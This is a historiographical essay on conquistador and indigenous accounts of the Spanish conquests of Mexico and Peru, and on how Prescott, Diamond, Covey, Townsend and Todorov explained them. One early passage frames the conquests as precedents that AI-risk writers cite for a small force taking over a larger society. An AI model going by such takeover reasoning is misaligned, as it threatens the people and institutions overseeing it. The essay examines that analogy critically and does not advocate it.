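# Conquistador accounts of the Spanish conquest and the historians who revised them

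## The two conquests and the writings that record them

Between 1519 and 1572, Spanish expeditions, fighting beside large numbers of indigenous allies, overthrew the two most powerful states in the Americas. The Aztec empire of central Mexico lost its capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The Incas of the Andes, who called their empire Tawantinsuyu, lost their ruler to a Spanish ambush in 1532 and their last refuge in 1572. Spaniards who took part wrote most of the early accounts. These writings are the source of the few-against-many account, the story that a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions by their own courage, skill or equipment.

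The accuracy of that account matters because it bears on whether a small group can seize a vastly larger society by itself or needs much of that society to fight on its side. Writers on AI risk have cited both conquests as precedents for a takeover by a small force. How strong those precedents are depends on who did the fighting and how far one can trust the men who described it.

### Mexico

The people of Tenochtitlan and its twin city Tlatelolco were the Mexica. They spoke Nahuatl, as did most of their neighbours and some of their bitterest enemies, and historians call all Nahuatl speakers Nahuas. A Nahua owed loyalty first to an altepetl, a city-state with its own land, history and ruler, the tlatoani. Nobody in central Mexico in 1519 thought of himself as an "Indian" who shared a cause with all other Indians. What we call the Aztec empire was an alliance of three city-states (Tenochtitlan,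 Texcoco and Tlacopan) that took tribute from hundreds of others.

Hernando Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in the spring of that year and marched inland, defying Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who had sent him. The Tlaxcalans, Nahuas whom the Mexica had long fought and never subdued, first attacked the Spaniards and then joined them. In October the combined force killed a great many people in the city of Cholula; historians dispute whether Cortés was preventing an ambush there. On 8 November he entered Tenochtitlan, where its tlatoani, Moctezuma, received him. Cortés reported that Moctezuma surrendered his sovereignty to the king of Spain and that the Spaniards imprisoned him within days. Many historians do not believe the surrender happened, and some also doubt that the imprisonment began so early.

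In the spring of 1520 Cortés left for the coast to deal with a rival Spanish force that Velázquez had sent after him. While he was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, attacked unarmed nobles and warriors who were dancing at the festival of Toxcatl. Alvarado's reasons are still disputed. The city rose against the Spaniards, and Cortés came back with the rival force added to his own. Moctezuma died in the fighting that followed. Most Spanish authors say he died from stones thrown by his own subjects, but several indigenous authors say the Spaniards killed him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fled the city with heavy losses.

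The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. More altepetl changed sides, carpenters and Tlaxcalan labourers built brigantines for the lake that surrounded the city, and the siege began in May 1521. It ended on 13 August with the capture of Cuauhtemoc, the last independent tlatoani. Huber and Schwaller (2025) point out in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* that this date marks the end of the conquest only in a narrow sense, because the Spaniards and their Nahua allies were still far from controlling the region when Cortés had Cuauhtemoc executed in 1525. The historian Camilla Townsend's *The 1522 Collective* and the introduction that follows it in the 2025 volume *After the Broken Spears* put the time it took to subject all of Mexico and Central America at nearly a century.

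The sequence above comes largely from Cortés. It matches, almost step for step, the extracts from his second and third letters that Nancy Fitch (2004) lists, which run from his meeting with the Tlaxcalan leader Xicotencatl to the capture of Cuauhtemoc. Even historians who distrust his explanations have few other sources from those years for dating the march.

### Peru

Francisco Pizarro first sailed south from Panama in November 1524, reached the Peruvian coast on a later voyage, and returned to Spain for a royal contract before attempting a conquest. The dates come from *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* (1970), a reprint of Clements Markham's 1872 translation of accounts by Xeres, Astete and other men who went with him. Modern historians usually spell the names Xerez and Estete. Pizarro left the coastal settlement of San Miguel in September 1532 and reached the highland town of Cajamarca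 on 15 November. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huascar in a civil war in Tawantinsuyu.

The next day the Spaniards seized Atahualpa. They numbered 168, according to James Lockhart's *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972, reissued 2022). Both the number of dead and what the Spaniards' priest told the Inca before the attack are disputed. Atahualpa offered a huge ransom in gold and silver and his people delivered it, but Pizarro put him to death in 1533. Markham called the execution murder, but Pedro Sancho, Pizarro's secretary, justified it in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (1917 translation) by saying that Atahualpa had secretly planned to attack the Spaniards with troops from Quito.

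Pizarro occupied Cuzco, the Inca capital, in November 1533 and recognised Manco Inca, another of the royal brothers, as ruler. In 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged the city for about a year. The siege failed, and Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the north-west. He and then his sons kept up an independent Inca state there until 1572, when a viceroy's army captured Vilcabamba and the Spaniards beheaded Manco's son Tupac Amaru in Cuzco. The war that began at Cajamarca therefore lasted forty years, though many popular accounts treat that first afternoon as the whole conquest.

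### How a conquest company worked

Cortés and Pizarro led expeditions that Spaniards called companies, in much the commercial sense of the word, rather than royal armies. *Financial History* (2016) quotes the historian Matthew Restall as saying that all the participants were to some extent investors in high-risk ventures. It also reports Lockhart's count of occupations among 47 founders of the city of Panama, only three of whom had a military trade. The rest were merchants, notaries, tailors, carpenters and the like, though they were well armed.

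Redondo Díaz, in *La organización de la «compaña» indiana de Hernán Cortés*, describes the terms on which conquistadors enlisted. Recruiters used banners and drums, as in Spain, but the likeness to a European army ended there. No royal inspector mustered the men, and nobody paid them a wage or an advance. Each man brought his own weapons, saw to his own food, and owed the leader for anything the leader supplied. In return he got a claim on the proceeds. Some of these came straight away, as barter, gifts, plunder and captives. The rest depended on the king, who could reward service with an office, a title or an encomienda. Most conquistadors wanted an encomienda, which granted them the labour and tribute of a named indigenous community.

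The division of plunder left most of the conquistadors disappointed. In Mexico the king's fifth came off first, then a second fifth that Cortés's men had agreed to give him. Together these took well over a third of the plunder before Velázquez's share and the other deductions. At Cajamarca, by Sancho's figures, the refined gold came to a little over 1.3 million pesos. The Crown took about a fifth, and Pizarro divided the rest according to his own judgement of each man's hardships and standing. According to World History Encyclopedia, claimants sued Cortés for dividing the plunder unfairly, and in Peru a feud over the spoils between Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro ended in Pizarro's murder.

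These arrangements produced several kinds of document. A man who wanted an encomienda had to convince a king across the ocean that he had earned it, so he submitted a probanza de méritos, a notarised file of sworn testimony about his services. A captain sent the Crown a formal report, called a carta de relación. When an official's conduct came under review, a judge held a residencia, in which the official's friends and enemies gave sworn evidence. Anyone writing under these conditions had a reason to exaggerate his own part and little reason to say much about what a Tlaxcalan commander had done beside him.

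Sancho explains that Pizarro let his older men go home and took care to win their good will, so that they would speak well of the country's wealth and draw more settlers to it. Philip Ainsworth Means, who translated Sancho's narrative, warned that Pizarro had inspired it to recover the emperor's favour, and that it is untrue in many places.

### The main texts

Cortés's letters to Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, are the foundational source for the conquest of Mexico. Among the men who served under him, the captain Andrés de Tapia wrote a short account, Francisco de Aguilar dictated his memories after becoming a Dominican friar, and Bernal Díaz del Castillo, by then a landholder in Guatemala, wrote a long and much-loved history that scholars now read with some suspicion. Another chronicler, Francisco López de Gómara, was Cortés's chaplain in Spain. Accounts of the conquest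 of Peru include those by Pizarro's secretaries, Xerez and Sancho, and his brother Hernando. In his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, Hernando Pizarro explains that he is writing because travellers from Peru have been giving the judges there inconsistent accounts.

The chief indigenous accounts in Nahuatl are the anonymous Annals of Tlatelolco and Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, which Nahua assistants wrote for the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of the rulers of Texcoco, wrote in Spanish, as did the friar Diego Durán, who came to Mexico as a small child and grew up speaking Nahuatl. In Vilcabamba, Titu Cusi Yupanqui, a son of Manco Inca, dictated his family's account of the conquest of Peru.

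| Author or text | Date | Present? | Written for | Earlier text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, letters | 1519–1526 | Yes | Charles V | None known |
| Tapia | 1540s or earlier | Yes | Uncertain | None known |
| Gómara | 1552 | No, never in America | Spanish readers; Cortés's heir | Cortés, Tapia |
| Aguilar | About 1560–1571 | Yes | Fellow Dominicans | Mainly memory |
| Díaz | 1560s and after; in print 1632 | Yes | The Crown and Spanish readers | Gómara, whom he attacks and also follows |
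| Annals of Tlatelolco | Disputed: 1528, 1540s or later | Unknown | Nahuas of Tlatelolco | Older local records |
| Florentine Codex, Book Twelve | 1550s–1570s | Some informants probably | Sahagún | Mainly interviews |
| Durán | About 1580 | No | Clergy | Aguilar; probably a lost Nahuatl history |
| Ixtlilxochitl | Early 1600s | No | Mostly Spanish readers | Texcocan records; later the friar Torquemada |
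| Hernando Pizarro | 1533 | Yes | Judges in Santo Domingo | None known |
| Xerez | 1534 | Yes | Francisco Pizarro; Spanish readers | Estete's report, which he includes whole |
| Sancho | 1534 | Yes | Charles V, on Pizarro's behalf | Takes up where Xerez stops |
| Titu Cusi | 1570 | No, a small child | The king of Spain | Family memory |

### Why agreement can mislead

The last column matters as much as the dates, because a dependent source takes its facts from another surviving text and so does not confirm it. For example, the story that the Mexica mistook Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god returning from the east, was popular among Franciscans and also appears in Ixtlilxochitl. Townsend has followed Ixtlilxochitl's work through his life. As a young man he kept close to the painted and written records he had from Texcoco, and the story enters his writing after he befriended the Franciscan chronicler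 Juan de Torquemada in middle age. His version is good evidence of what educated people in Mexico were repeating in the early 1600s, but it is not a separate indigenous witness, since it adds nothing to what the friars had already written about the events of 1519.

The same caution applies wherever Gómara follows Cortés's letters, and to every later author who followed Gómara. Dependent texts can still be useful, since Gómara knew Cortés and may have learned details from him in conversation. Copying can even help with dating. Townsend notes that Nahua writers who did not know one another recorded the story of a captive Mexica noblewoman, Chimalaxochitzin, in exactly the same words. This shows that they drew on a memorised text older than any of their manuscripts, but those manuscripts still preserve only one telling of the story.

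### What dates from the time

Few Spanish eyewitness accounts of the conquest of Mexico date from the war itself. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), an article on the Quetzalcoatl legend, Townsend names Cortés's letters as the only documents on the conquest that were undoubtedly written at the time by someone who was certainly there. A petition of 1519, which Huber and Schwaller describe as the earliest Spanish document from Mexican soil, has the signatures of 346 members of the expedition, but it is not a narrative of the war. The other Spanish eyewitnesses wrote later, Aguilar and Díaz some forty years after the siege of Tenochtitlan. The opening stage of the conquest of Peru is better documented, with several participants' reports from 1533 and 1534.

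*Burying the White Gods* reports that no Nahua sources survive from the years of the conquest or from the 1520s and 1530s. Before the Spaniards came, Nahuas had recorded events in painted year-by-year timelines, which trained speakers expanded on aloud. Those speakers died, many of them in the epidemics, and it took the friars and their pupils years to fit the Roman alphabet to Nahuatl sounds. In more recent work, Townsend now counts about twenty Nahuatl sources from the earliest colonial decades, but they are things like census records, wills, petitions and Christian texts. The first history-writing projects began in the 1540s and 1550s.

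She also argues that later manuscripts preserve older material, and that historians can sometimes prove it. Alonso de Molina's dictionary of 1571 lists a Nahuatl word for "cow" that means "one with horns". Nahuas had used the word only briefly before they adopted the Spanish *vaca*, so Molina must have collected it long before he published. This method works well for vocabulary but is much harder to apply to a story about what Moctezuma thought in 1519, because a plausible speech contains no similar evidence of its age.

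In *Los Anales de Tlatelolco*, Prem and Dyckerhoff found weak evidence for the traditional date of the Annals of Tlatelolco, a Nahuatl history that reference books long dated to 1528, only seven years after the siege. Of the two surviving manuscripts, only the younger, probably from the seventeenth century, gives this date, and there it introduces just one of the five documents that make up the Annals. The sentence containing the date describes the book as made "long ago", so whoever added it was writing later. Part of another document, also found only in the younger copy, calls Cortés "the Marquess", a title he received in July 1529. Prem and Dyckerhoff conclude that this part could not have been written before 1533.

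They did find one sign of an early origin. In the opening pages of the older manuscript, the lines run straight across two facing pages, perhaps because the scribe still had the layout of a painted strip in mind. According to a catalogue entry on the *Anales de Tlatelolco*, Lockhart dated the older manuscript to 1560 and the younger to the mid-seventeenth century, and thought there might have been a lost original from 1528. He dated the account of the conquest itself to the 1540s. That is early enough that the author may well have lived through the siege, but it is still some twenty years after the events and under Spanish rule.

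## The view that a few hundred Spaniards conquered two empires

Spaniards were already describing the conquest as a victory of few over many in the first printed reports. Xerez, Pizarro's secretary, opened his 1534 narrative by asking when "such great exploits" had "been achieved by so few against so many", and he boasted that the Spaniards never had more than two or three hundred men together.

The boast had some basis in fact. By the figures in *Burying the White Gods*, Cortés entered a city of a quarter of a million people with about five hundred Spaniards, and twenty-one months later he held its ruins. At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards seized a ruler in front of his own followers without losing a man. Neither empire recovered. Cortés did not hide his indigenous allies. He wrote that the people of Tenochtitlan fled from the multitude of these allies, but added that "without us, they would have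 had no fear of them". On this view, the allies followed from Spanish success, which still had to be explained. One of Pizarro's companions thought the only possible explanation was the grace of God. Later writers offered other explanations, such as the genius of a commander, the superiority of a civilisation, or steel and disease, but they kept the same lopsided numbers.

### Gómara's hero

Gómara, who never saw America, told the conquest of Mexico as the story of one man, Cortés. According to León Cázares's *Francisco López de Gómara* (2012), Gómara was working on the account by 1545, when he and Cortés both lived in Valladolid. His direct informants included Cortés himself and Tapia, who stayed loyal to Cortés all his life.

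In a dedication of 1545, Gómara distinguished a history of a captain's deeds, which an author may write while the man is alive, from a life, which must also reveal his vices and has to wait until he is dead. Cortés died in December 1547, and León Cázares thinks Gómara then gave his account of the conquest its final form as a biography. The book came out in 1552 in two parts. Roa-de-la-Carrera describes them as a general history of the Indies followed by the conquest of Mexico and the feats of Cortés, presented as a unique event. The John Carter Brown Library's *La istoria de las Indias. y Conquista de Mexico*, a catalogue note on the first edition, calls it a heroic tale in which Cortés appears as a modern equal of Alexander the Great.

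Gómara told the story of the conquest as a biography of Cortés, and that choice settled much of his explanation in advance. The Tlaxcalans enter when Cortés meets them and matter for what they do for him. Gómara did understand that Mexico had politics of its own. He wrote that Moctezuma's truest reason for not attacking the Spaniards was that the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and many others would have risen against him at once. But he presents these enmities as an opportunity for Cortés and does not treat Moctezuma's enemies as people who helped shape the war.

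Historians long called Gómara Cortés's chaplain, secretary and paid biographer. Martínez Martínez (2010), in *Francisco López de Gómara y Hernán Cortés*, notes that recent scholars doubt this, and that until then documents had proved a connection only with Cortés's son Martín. She published two statements that Gómara made under oath. In 1549, testifying for Cortés's executors in a lawsuit over a dowry, he swore that he had known Cortés for nineteen or twenty years, since the conqueror's first return from Mexico. Biographers had previously placed their meeting on the Algiers expedition of 1541. Two years after that testimony, he gave evidence in a suit that merchants had brought against Martín. In his will of 1559, according to León Cázares, he recorded that Martín owed him nine years of unpaid sums. So Gómara may not have been Cortés's chaplain, but he was certainly attached to the family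 and expected money from it.

On 17 November 1553, less than a year after Gómara's history was first printed, Prince Philip, the future Philip II, ordered officials to collect every copy and send it to the Council of the Indies. His only stated reason was that it was not fitting for anyone to sell, read or print the book. The Catholic Encyclopedia, on New Advent, adds that he set a fine of 200,000 maravedís for reprinting it and that the prohibition stood until 1727. It suggests that Gómara's errors may have been the cause, while others have pointed to his criticism of the Crown's servants. A bookseller's note, Crouch Rare Books' *The Conquest of Mexico*, proposes that the Crown was reacting to the Cortés family's claims in Mexico. Nobody has produced a document that proves this, but it fits the book well. Gómara dedicated the Mexican part to Martín Cortés, whose vassals and property were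 in New Spain, and told him that he should inherit the history just as he had inherited the estate. The book also credited the conquest of Mexico to Martín's father, which would have been unwelcome to a Crown that wanted to limit what it owed the conquerors' heirs.

The ban did not work. A new edition appeared in Zaragoza in 1554, and translations followed in Italian, French and English. Gómara had expected translations and warned his readers not to bother with a Latin one because he had already begun his own.

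### Prescott's ranking of civilisations

The Bostonian William Hickling Prescott published his *History of the Conquest of Mexico* in 1843 and its companion on Peru in 1847. According to *Narrando a Conquista* (Kalil and Fernandes, 2019), archives were disorderly where they existed at all, so Prescott relied on scholars and booksellers in Europe to send him material. He kept strictly to the documents on matters of fact, which gave the old story of a few hundred Spaniards conquering two empires a scholarly authority it had not had before.

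Prescott arranged his facts like a historical novelist. His history of Mexico opens with a long account of indigenous civilisation, which he called the philosophical part, then narrates the conquest and ends with a biography of Cortés. He wanted the whole work to read as a personal history with Cortés as its hero. Kalil and Fernandes trace this plan to the Spanish writer Antonio de Solís, whose history of 1684 had echoed the sixteenth-century chroniclers. Despite his archival research, Prescott's account therefore still largely followed Cortés's own.

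Prescott thought the Aztecs had admirable qualities but lived by superstition, and that the more rational Spaniards were bound to defeat them because civilisation always triumphs over less developed societies. He ranked Spain, in turn, below the United States, contrasting Spanish Catholicism and absolutism with the Protestantism and freedom of his own country. José Fernando Ramírez, who annotated one of the two Mexican translations, objected to the picture of the Aztecs as barbarians. When Prescott called Nahuatl unmusical, Ramírez answered that an ear accustomed to "Yankee Doodle" was not a competent judge. Mexican critics also complained that Prescott made little use of indigenous documents, an objection historians raised again more than a century later.

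Dyck (2024) argues in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that scholars kept asking Prescott's question, how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of massive empires, long after they stopped believing his answer.

### Diamond's explanation from geography

The most widely read modern explanation of the conquest is *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) by the biologist Jared Diamond, whose argument begins thousands of years before any Spaniard sailed. Few wild animals are suitable for domestication, because a species must tolerate captivity, grow quickly, accept a human as its leader and not panic in a pen. Eurasia, the largest landmass, had the most candidates. The Americas had lost over 80 per cent of their large mammals about 13,000 years ago, including native horses and camels, and were left with the llama and alpaca. *The Evolution of Guns and Germs*, an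 essay in which Diamond makes the same argument more briefly, explains how geography then widened the gap. Eurasia runs east to west, so crops and herds could spread at one latitude through familiar climates and day lengths. The Americas run north to south, and llamas never reached Mexico, while maize took thousands of years to adapt to the north.

Farming and herding can feed ten to a hundred times as many people as hunting and gathering. The surplus supports people who grow no food, such as smiths, scribes, officials and full-time soldiers. Their work led to steel, writing, ocean-going ships and states able to pay for them. Livestock gave Eurasians cavalry and diseases. Diamond traces measles and smallpox to infections of cattle, and influenza to pigs. Crowded towns kept such diseases circulating, and over the centuries the survivors' descendants acquired some resistance.

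By 1532, Pizarro had ships to bring him to Peru, and smallpox had arrived before him. It killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in about 1526 and then his heir, and their deaths set off the war between Atahualpa and Huascar. Guns mattered little, since Pizarro had only a dozen. Steel swords cut through quilted armour, steel helmets stopped clubs, and foot soldiers in the open could hardly resist a cavalry charge. Diamond also counts writing among the Spaniards' advantages, because he thinks it gave them a wider knowledge of human behaviour.

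Diamond's explanation does not require Europeans to be cleverer than anyone else, and he says outright that they are not. He guesses that New Guineans, among whom he worked for decades, are on average more intelligent than Europeans. On this point he breaks completely with Prescott. But he still asks how 168 Spaniards "crushed a Native American army 500 times more numerous", and he anticipates the reply that they had help. He argues that many allies would never have joined if the Spaniards had not already won devastating victories unassisted and shown that resistance was futile.

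Cajamarca is weak evidence for this. The witnesses Diamond quotes say that the people in the square were unarmed and that nobody raised a weapon against a Spaniard, so the massacre cannot show how steel fares against clubs. The fighting that followed is better evidence. On the march to Cuzco, by Diamond's count, forces of 80, 30, 110 and 40 horsemen won four battles against thousands or tens of thousands of men who by then knew about horses. In 1536, when an Inca army tried to storm Lima, a cavalry charge killed its general and all his commanders. These victories are hard to explain without horses and steel. But the figures for the four battles cover only Spanish horsemen, and Andean soldiers and Africans also fought alongside the Spaniards in Peru.

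The odds against the Spaniards also tend to grow as the story is retold. Diamond gives Atahualpa about 40,000 soldiers in the essay and 80,000 in the book. He puts the nearest other Spaniards a thousand miles away in Panama, although Pizarro had left some at San Miguel, on the Peruvian coast. Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) says that Atahualpa's men outnumbered Pizarro's "476 to one". That ratio is 80,000 divided by 168, so it looks exact but rests on a disputed estimate of the Inca army.

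### Covey's objection

In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (2019), R. Alan Covey, an anthropologist who studies the Incas, objects to drawing conclusions about world history from that afternoon. Covey finds Prescott more cautious than Diamond, because Prescott at least treated Cajamarca as one important moment in a long conquest. In Covey's view, the Spaniards used negotiations to lure Atahualpa into an ambush, and the encounter was not a battle.

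Pizarro's men did not think they had conquered an empire when they captured Atahualpa. Seizing a noble and holding him for ransom was an old Iberian practice, and Charles V's forces had recently done the same to the king of France in 1525 and the pope in 1527. Both captives paid heavily and went free. After executing Atahualpa, Pizarro immediately chose an Inca prince to succeed him, which makes little sense if he thought the Inca state had already fallen to Spain.

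Diamond's explanation depends on Atahualpa having been an absolute monarch, so that capturing him gave the Spaniards control of the whole chain of command. Covey replies, based on two accounts printed in 1534, that the Spaniards knew before they reached Cajamarca that Huascar was the acknowledged ruler and Atahualpa a rebel governor. This part of Covey's case is less secure than the rest, because Pizarro had executed Atahualpa by the time the accounts were printed, and the men involved had good reason to call Atahualpa a usurper.

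Covey also traces how the meaning of Atahualpa's capture changed. Pizarro had repeatedly broken the terms of his royal contract, but his success made the Crown more willing to forgive him. Spanish writers of the 1600s treated Pizarro's survival as a miracle in favour of Catholic empire. By the 1700s the Crown found it convenient to regard Atahualpa as a true sovereign whose direct heir was Charles V. In 1846 the sixteen-year-old John Everett Millais painted the capture after reading an English description of it, and the painting later appeared on the cover of *Guns, Germs, and Steel*.

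This undermines Diamond's opening scene much more than his theory. His explanation of why horses and smallpox came from Eurasia does not depend on whether Cajamarca was a battle or a kidnapping. Covey's essay also does not explain the later cavalry victories, but it removes the best-known example of a tiny army beating a huge one in the field.

### Townsend's defence of technology

Townsend rejects much of the traditional story, but her article *Burying the White Gods* contains one of the best defences of Diamond. She complains that historians have not given *Guns, Germs, and Steel* the attention it deserves, although Diamond repeats the legend of Cortés as a returning god, which her article attacks. She thinks scholars avoid technology because they fear that a better-equipped people will look like a better people. She quotes Felipe Fernández-Armesto, who wanted to explode the notion that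 Spaniards were better "technically, morally or intellectually", and asks why anyone should treat the three as the same. The Mexica had an accurate calendar, superb goldwork and books, but they had been full-time farmers for a much shorter time than Eurasians, and Townsend thinks that is enough to explain the gap in equipment.

She defines technology broadly enough to include ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. In her view the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground, where crossbow bolts and gunshot went through cotton armour and a few horsemen could turn a fight. They were vulnerable in the city, and between four and six hundred of them died on the retreat of June 1520, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. They survived the disaster partly because more ships kept arriving, seven in the middle of 1520 and three early in 1521. By late April 1521 Cortés had 86 horsemen,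 118 crossbowmen and gunners and some 700 foot soldiers.

The Mexica studied these weapons and found ways to counter some of them. They made longer spears to use against riders, and canoe crews learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them. They captured a cannon but had no powder to fire it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it. Later Nahua accounts mention metal repeatedly. Townsend finds that the word for it appears more often than any other in Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex.

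She accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without indigenous allies. But she argues that technology kept those allies on their side, because it let the Spaniards destroy towns that refused them and offered the prospect of endless reinforcements. After the Spaniards suffered a serious defeat in 1521, many allies withdrew. Cortés writes that a ship then brought powder and crossbows, and in his next sentence he reports that the surrounding peoples came back to him.

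Her account of what moved the allies is the weakest part of her case, because the evidence for it comes largely from Cortés. The same article calls his letters masterful constructions "loaded with political agendas". He had good reason to tell the king that the Tlaxcalans and others submitted out of fear of Spanish arms, rather than that they had picked a useful partner for a war of their own. Her evidence that the weapons worked is better, since Nahua writers also describe their effects.

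Townsend concludes that Cortés, or some expedition soon after his, was bound to defeat the Aztecs because Europe could keep sending men and ships. This does not mean the first five hundred men could have done it alone.

### Facts and inferences

The few-against-many account is right about several major facts. There were few Spaniards, they and their allies took both capitals within a few years of arriving, and Spanish rule on the American mainland lasted until the 1820s.

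Some writers treat the number of Spaniards as the number of people fighting the empire. This is plainly wrong for Tenochtitlan but close to the truth for Cajamarca, where Pizarro had no allied army with him. However, the people he attacked there were unarmed and had come to a meeting. The ambush is good evidence that a small group can seize a ruler by treachery, but it mainly gained Pizarro time. Diamond himself points out that Pizarro used the eight months of Atahualpa's captivity to explore the country and send to Panama for more men.

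It is equally risky to infer the qualities of the first few hundred conquerors from three centuries of Spanish rule, because much of that rule was the work of people who came later. Dyck describes Spanish administrators and settlers who burned land titles, rewrote Inca history and moved communities off their lands. In Peru, they did this most under the viceroy Francisco de Toledo, a generation after Pizarro's death.

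Dyck finds it misleading to ask how so few defeated so many, and would rather ask how such different people came to fight on the same side. Even with the allies counted, historians still have to explain how the Spaniards, a small minority on the winning side, ended up ruling the people who had fought beside them. The ships Townsend points to are a good part of the explanation, because the Spaniards, unlike their allies, could send across the ocean for more men and weapons.

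## The view that the Spaniards were better at reading people and signs

Moctezuma let Cortés into Tenochtitlan, and Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca with unarmed attendants. Horses and ships do not explain these decisions, and several writers have looked for an explanation in how the two sides thought and communicated. They argue that the Spaniards quickly understood what the people they met wanted and feared, and used it, while the two rulers misjudged the Spaniards until it was too late.

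### Todorov's argument

The best-known version of this view comes from Tzvetan Todorov, a Bulgarian-born literary theorist who worked in Paris and published his book on the conquest in French in 1982. In the current Spanish edition, *La conquista de América*, Todorov (2024) condemns what happened in the sixteenth century as the greatest genocide in human history and describes himself as more a moralist than a historian.

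*Una sinopsis de La conquista de América* (Castany Prado, 2021) summarizes Todorov's argument page by page. Todorov accepts the usual reasons for the Spanish victory, including Moctezuma's hesitation, his subjects' resentment, steel and smallpox. He even describes Cortés's force as a Tlaxcalan army that the Spaniards supported and commanded. He also attributes the victory to a difference in communication.

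Todorov argues that people communicate both with one another and with the world, meaning their community, nature and the gods, and that the Aztecs gave priority to communicating with the world. Calendars, ritual and omens fixed the meaning of events in their tightly ordered society, so when something strange happened they asked how to find out what it meant, whereas a Spaniard would have asked what to do about it. Moctezuma therefore made poor use of his excellent spies. He took their reports to diviners and avoided dealing with the Spaniards directly.

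The Spaniards also fitted none of the Aztecs' categories of foreigner, which covered Tlaxcalans and despised barbarians further off, so the Aztecs fell back on the idea that the newcomers were gods. They soon dropped it, Todorov says, but by then they had lost. They expected the future to repeat the past, and the speech they valued most was memorised and ceremonial, which left them badly prepared for an event without precedent. Moctezuma's messages had the opposite of the effect he wanted, as when he sent gold to persuade the Spaniards to leave and they became more eager to advance.

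Cortés looked for information before gold. He found two interpreters: Jerónimo de Aguilar, a castaway who had learned Maya during years in Yucatán, and Malinche, an indigenous woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl. Through them he learned how divided the Aztec empire was. He also managed appearances by burying dead horses at night, so that people would go on believing that horses were immortal, and by staging displays with cavalry and cannon. In Todorov's view, Cortés chose words for their effect on the listener, while the Aztecs expected words to follow from the things they described.

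Todorov thought that Europeans' skill with people had made them lose the sense of belonging to an ordered world, and he did not conclude that they were better off. He also found the supposedly Aztec way of thinking in Columbus, who collected biblical prophecies of his own voyages and decided that a river must carry gold because it reminded him of the Tagus. This is a problem for the theory, because if Columbus reasoned much as Moctezuma did, the contrast may be between Cortés and most other people of his time rather than between two civilisations.

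### Literacy and information

Diamond uses his claim about writing to explain why Atahualpa walked into such an obvious trap. The emperor had never heard of an overseas invasion anywhere. He knew of Pizarro's men only by word of mouth, mainly from an envoy who had visited them briefly and thought they were poor fighters.

Pizarro could not read. This does not refute the claim, since an illiterate man can still learn from a literate society, but he hardly needed book learning at Cajamarca. He knew what Cortés had done in Mexico and how Iberian soldiers held nobles for ransom, and he could have learned both by talking to people in Panama. There is better evidence for Atahualpa's ignorance than for Pizarro's learning, and distance explains much of that ignorance, because no one in Peru had regular news from Mexico.

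Todorov makes a bolder claim, that writing is a sign of how a people's mental structures have developed. He says the Incas, who had only knotted cords, believed most firmly that the Spaniards were divine, the Aztecs, who had some writing, believed it for a while, and the Maya, who had the most writing, never believed it. Three cases are very few, and the comparison is only as good as the reports of these beliefs. The Maya case also has a simpler explanation. Aguilar and another castaway, Gonzalo Guerrero, had lived among the Maya for years before Cortés arrived, and Guerrero became a chief and died fighting the Spaniards. People who had known Spaniards as captives and neighbours had little reason to take them for gods.

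Townsend argues more convincingly in *Burying the White Gods* that the Spaniards had an advantage in information, which they owed to a network of printers, officials and sailors. This advantage doesn't require any difference in how Spaniards and Nahuas reasoned. By 1504, Vespucci had suggested in print that the lands across the Atlantic were a new world. In 1509 the Spanish Crown forbade its officials to obstruct news from the Indies, and by 1511 educated Europeans could read a Latin collection of reports about them. When the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures in Brussels in the summer of 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the Aztecs had not yet settled on a name for the Spaniards who had sent them.

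### Who wrote that the Spaniards were gods

The paralysis Todorov describes depends heavily on the belief that the Spaniards were divine, so it matters who reported that belief and when. Townsend draws on Susan Gillespie's study of every sixteenth-century text in which Quetzalcoatl appears, and shows that the story grew over about forty years.

Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. In the welcome speech he attributes to Moctezuma, the Mexica have been expecting the descendants of an unnamed human lord who once led their ancestors. Spanish texts of the 1530s about the Aztec past describe a ruler who leaves with his followers. He is also mortal, and is usually named Huemac or Topiltzin. Authors did not call him Quetzalcoatl until the 1540s, and at first they did so only in Spanish.

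The Franciscan Motolinía, who had reached Mexico in 1524, then connected Quetzalcoatl with Cortés. He wrote that people saw the white sails and said their god was coming and bringing his temples by sea. Once the Spaniards landed, he added, people decided that they were many gods rather than that one. Gómara put the identification into print in 1552. *How Did the "White" God Come to Mexico?* (Martínez Baracs 2021), a review of a book by the German scholar Stefan Heep, quotes Gómara's sentence. That sentence has Quetzalcoatl, whose return the people awaited, arriving with his temples on his back. The temples suggest that Gómara was following Motolinía or someone who had read him, in which case the two men are not independent witnesses.

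All the familiar elements come together only in Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, which Sahagún edited in the 1560s. In it, Moctezuma concludes that Quetzalcoatl has returned and sends him the god's regalia. Gillespie and Townsend date the story as we know it from this text. They are right about the full version, but Gómara's one sentence already contains a departed god, an expected return and a fleet, so the core of the story is at least ten years older.

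Townsend has other reasons for doubting that the story of Cortés being taken for Quetzalcoatl goes back to 1519. Quetzalcoatl was not a leading god in Tenochtitlan, and his great centre was Cholula, where Cortés's men carried out a massacre. The gentle Quetzalcoatl who hated human sacrifice looks like a Christian invention. Popular versions emphasize the calendar, since the Aztecs did associate the god with the year One Reed, which fell in 1519. But in Book Twelve people also take Juan de Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl, and he explored the coast in 1518, a year too early to match One Reed.

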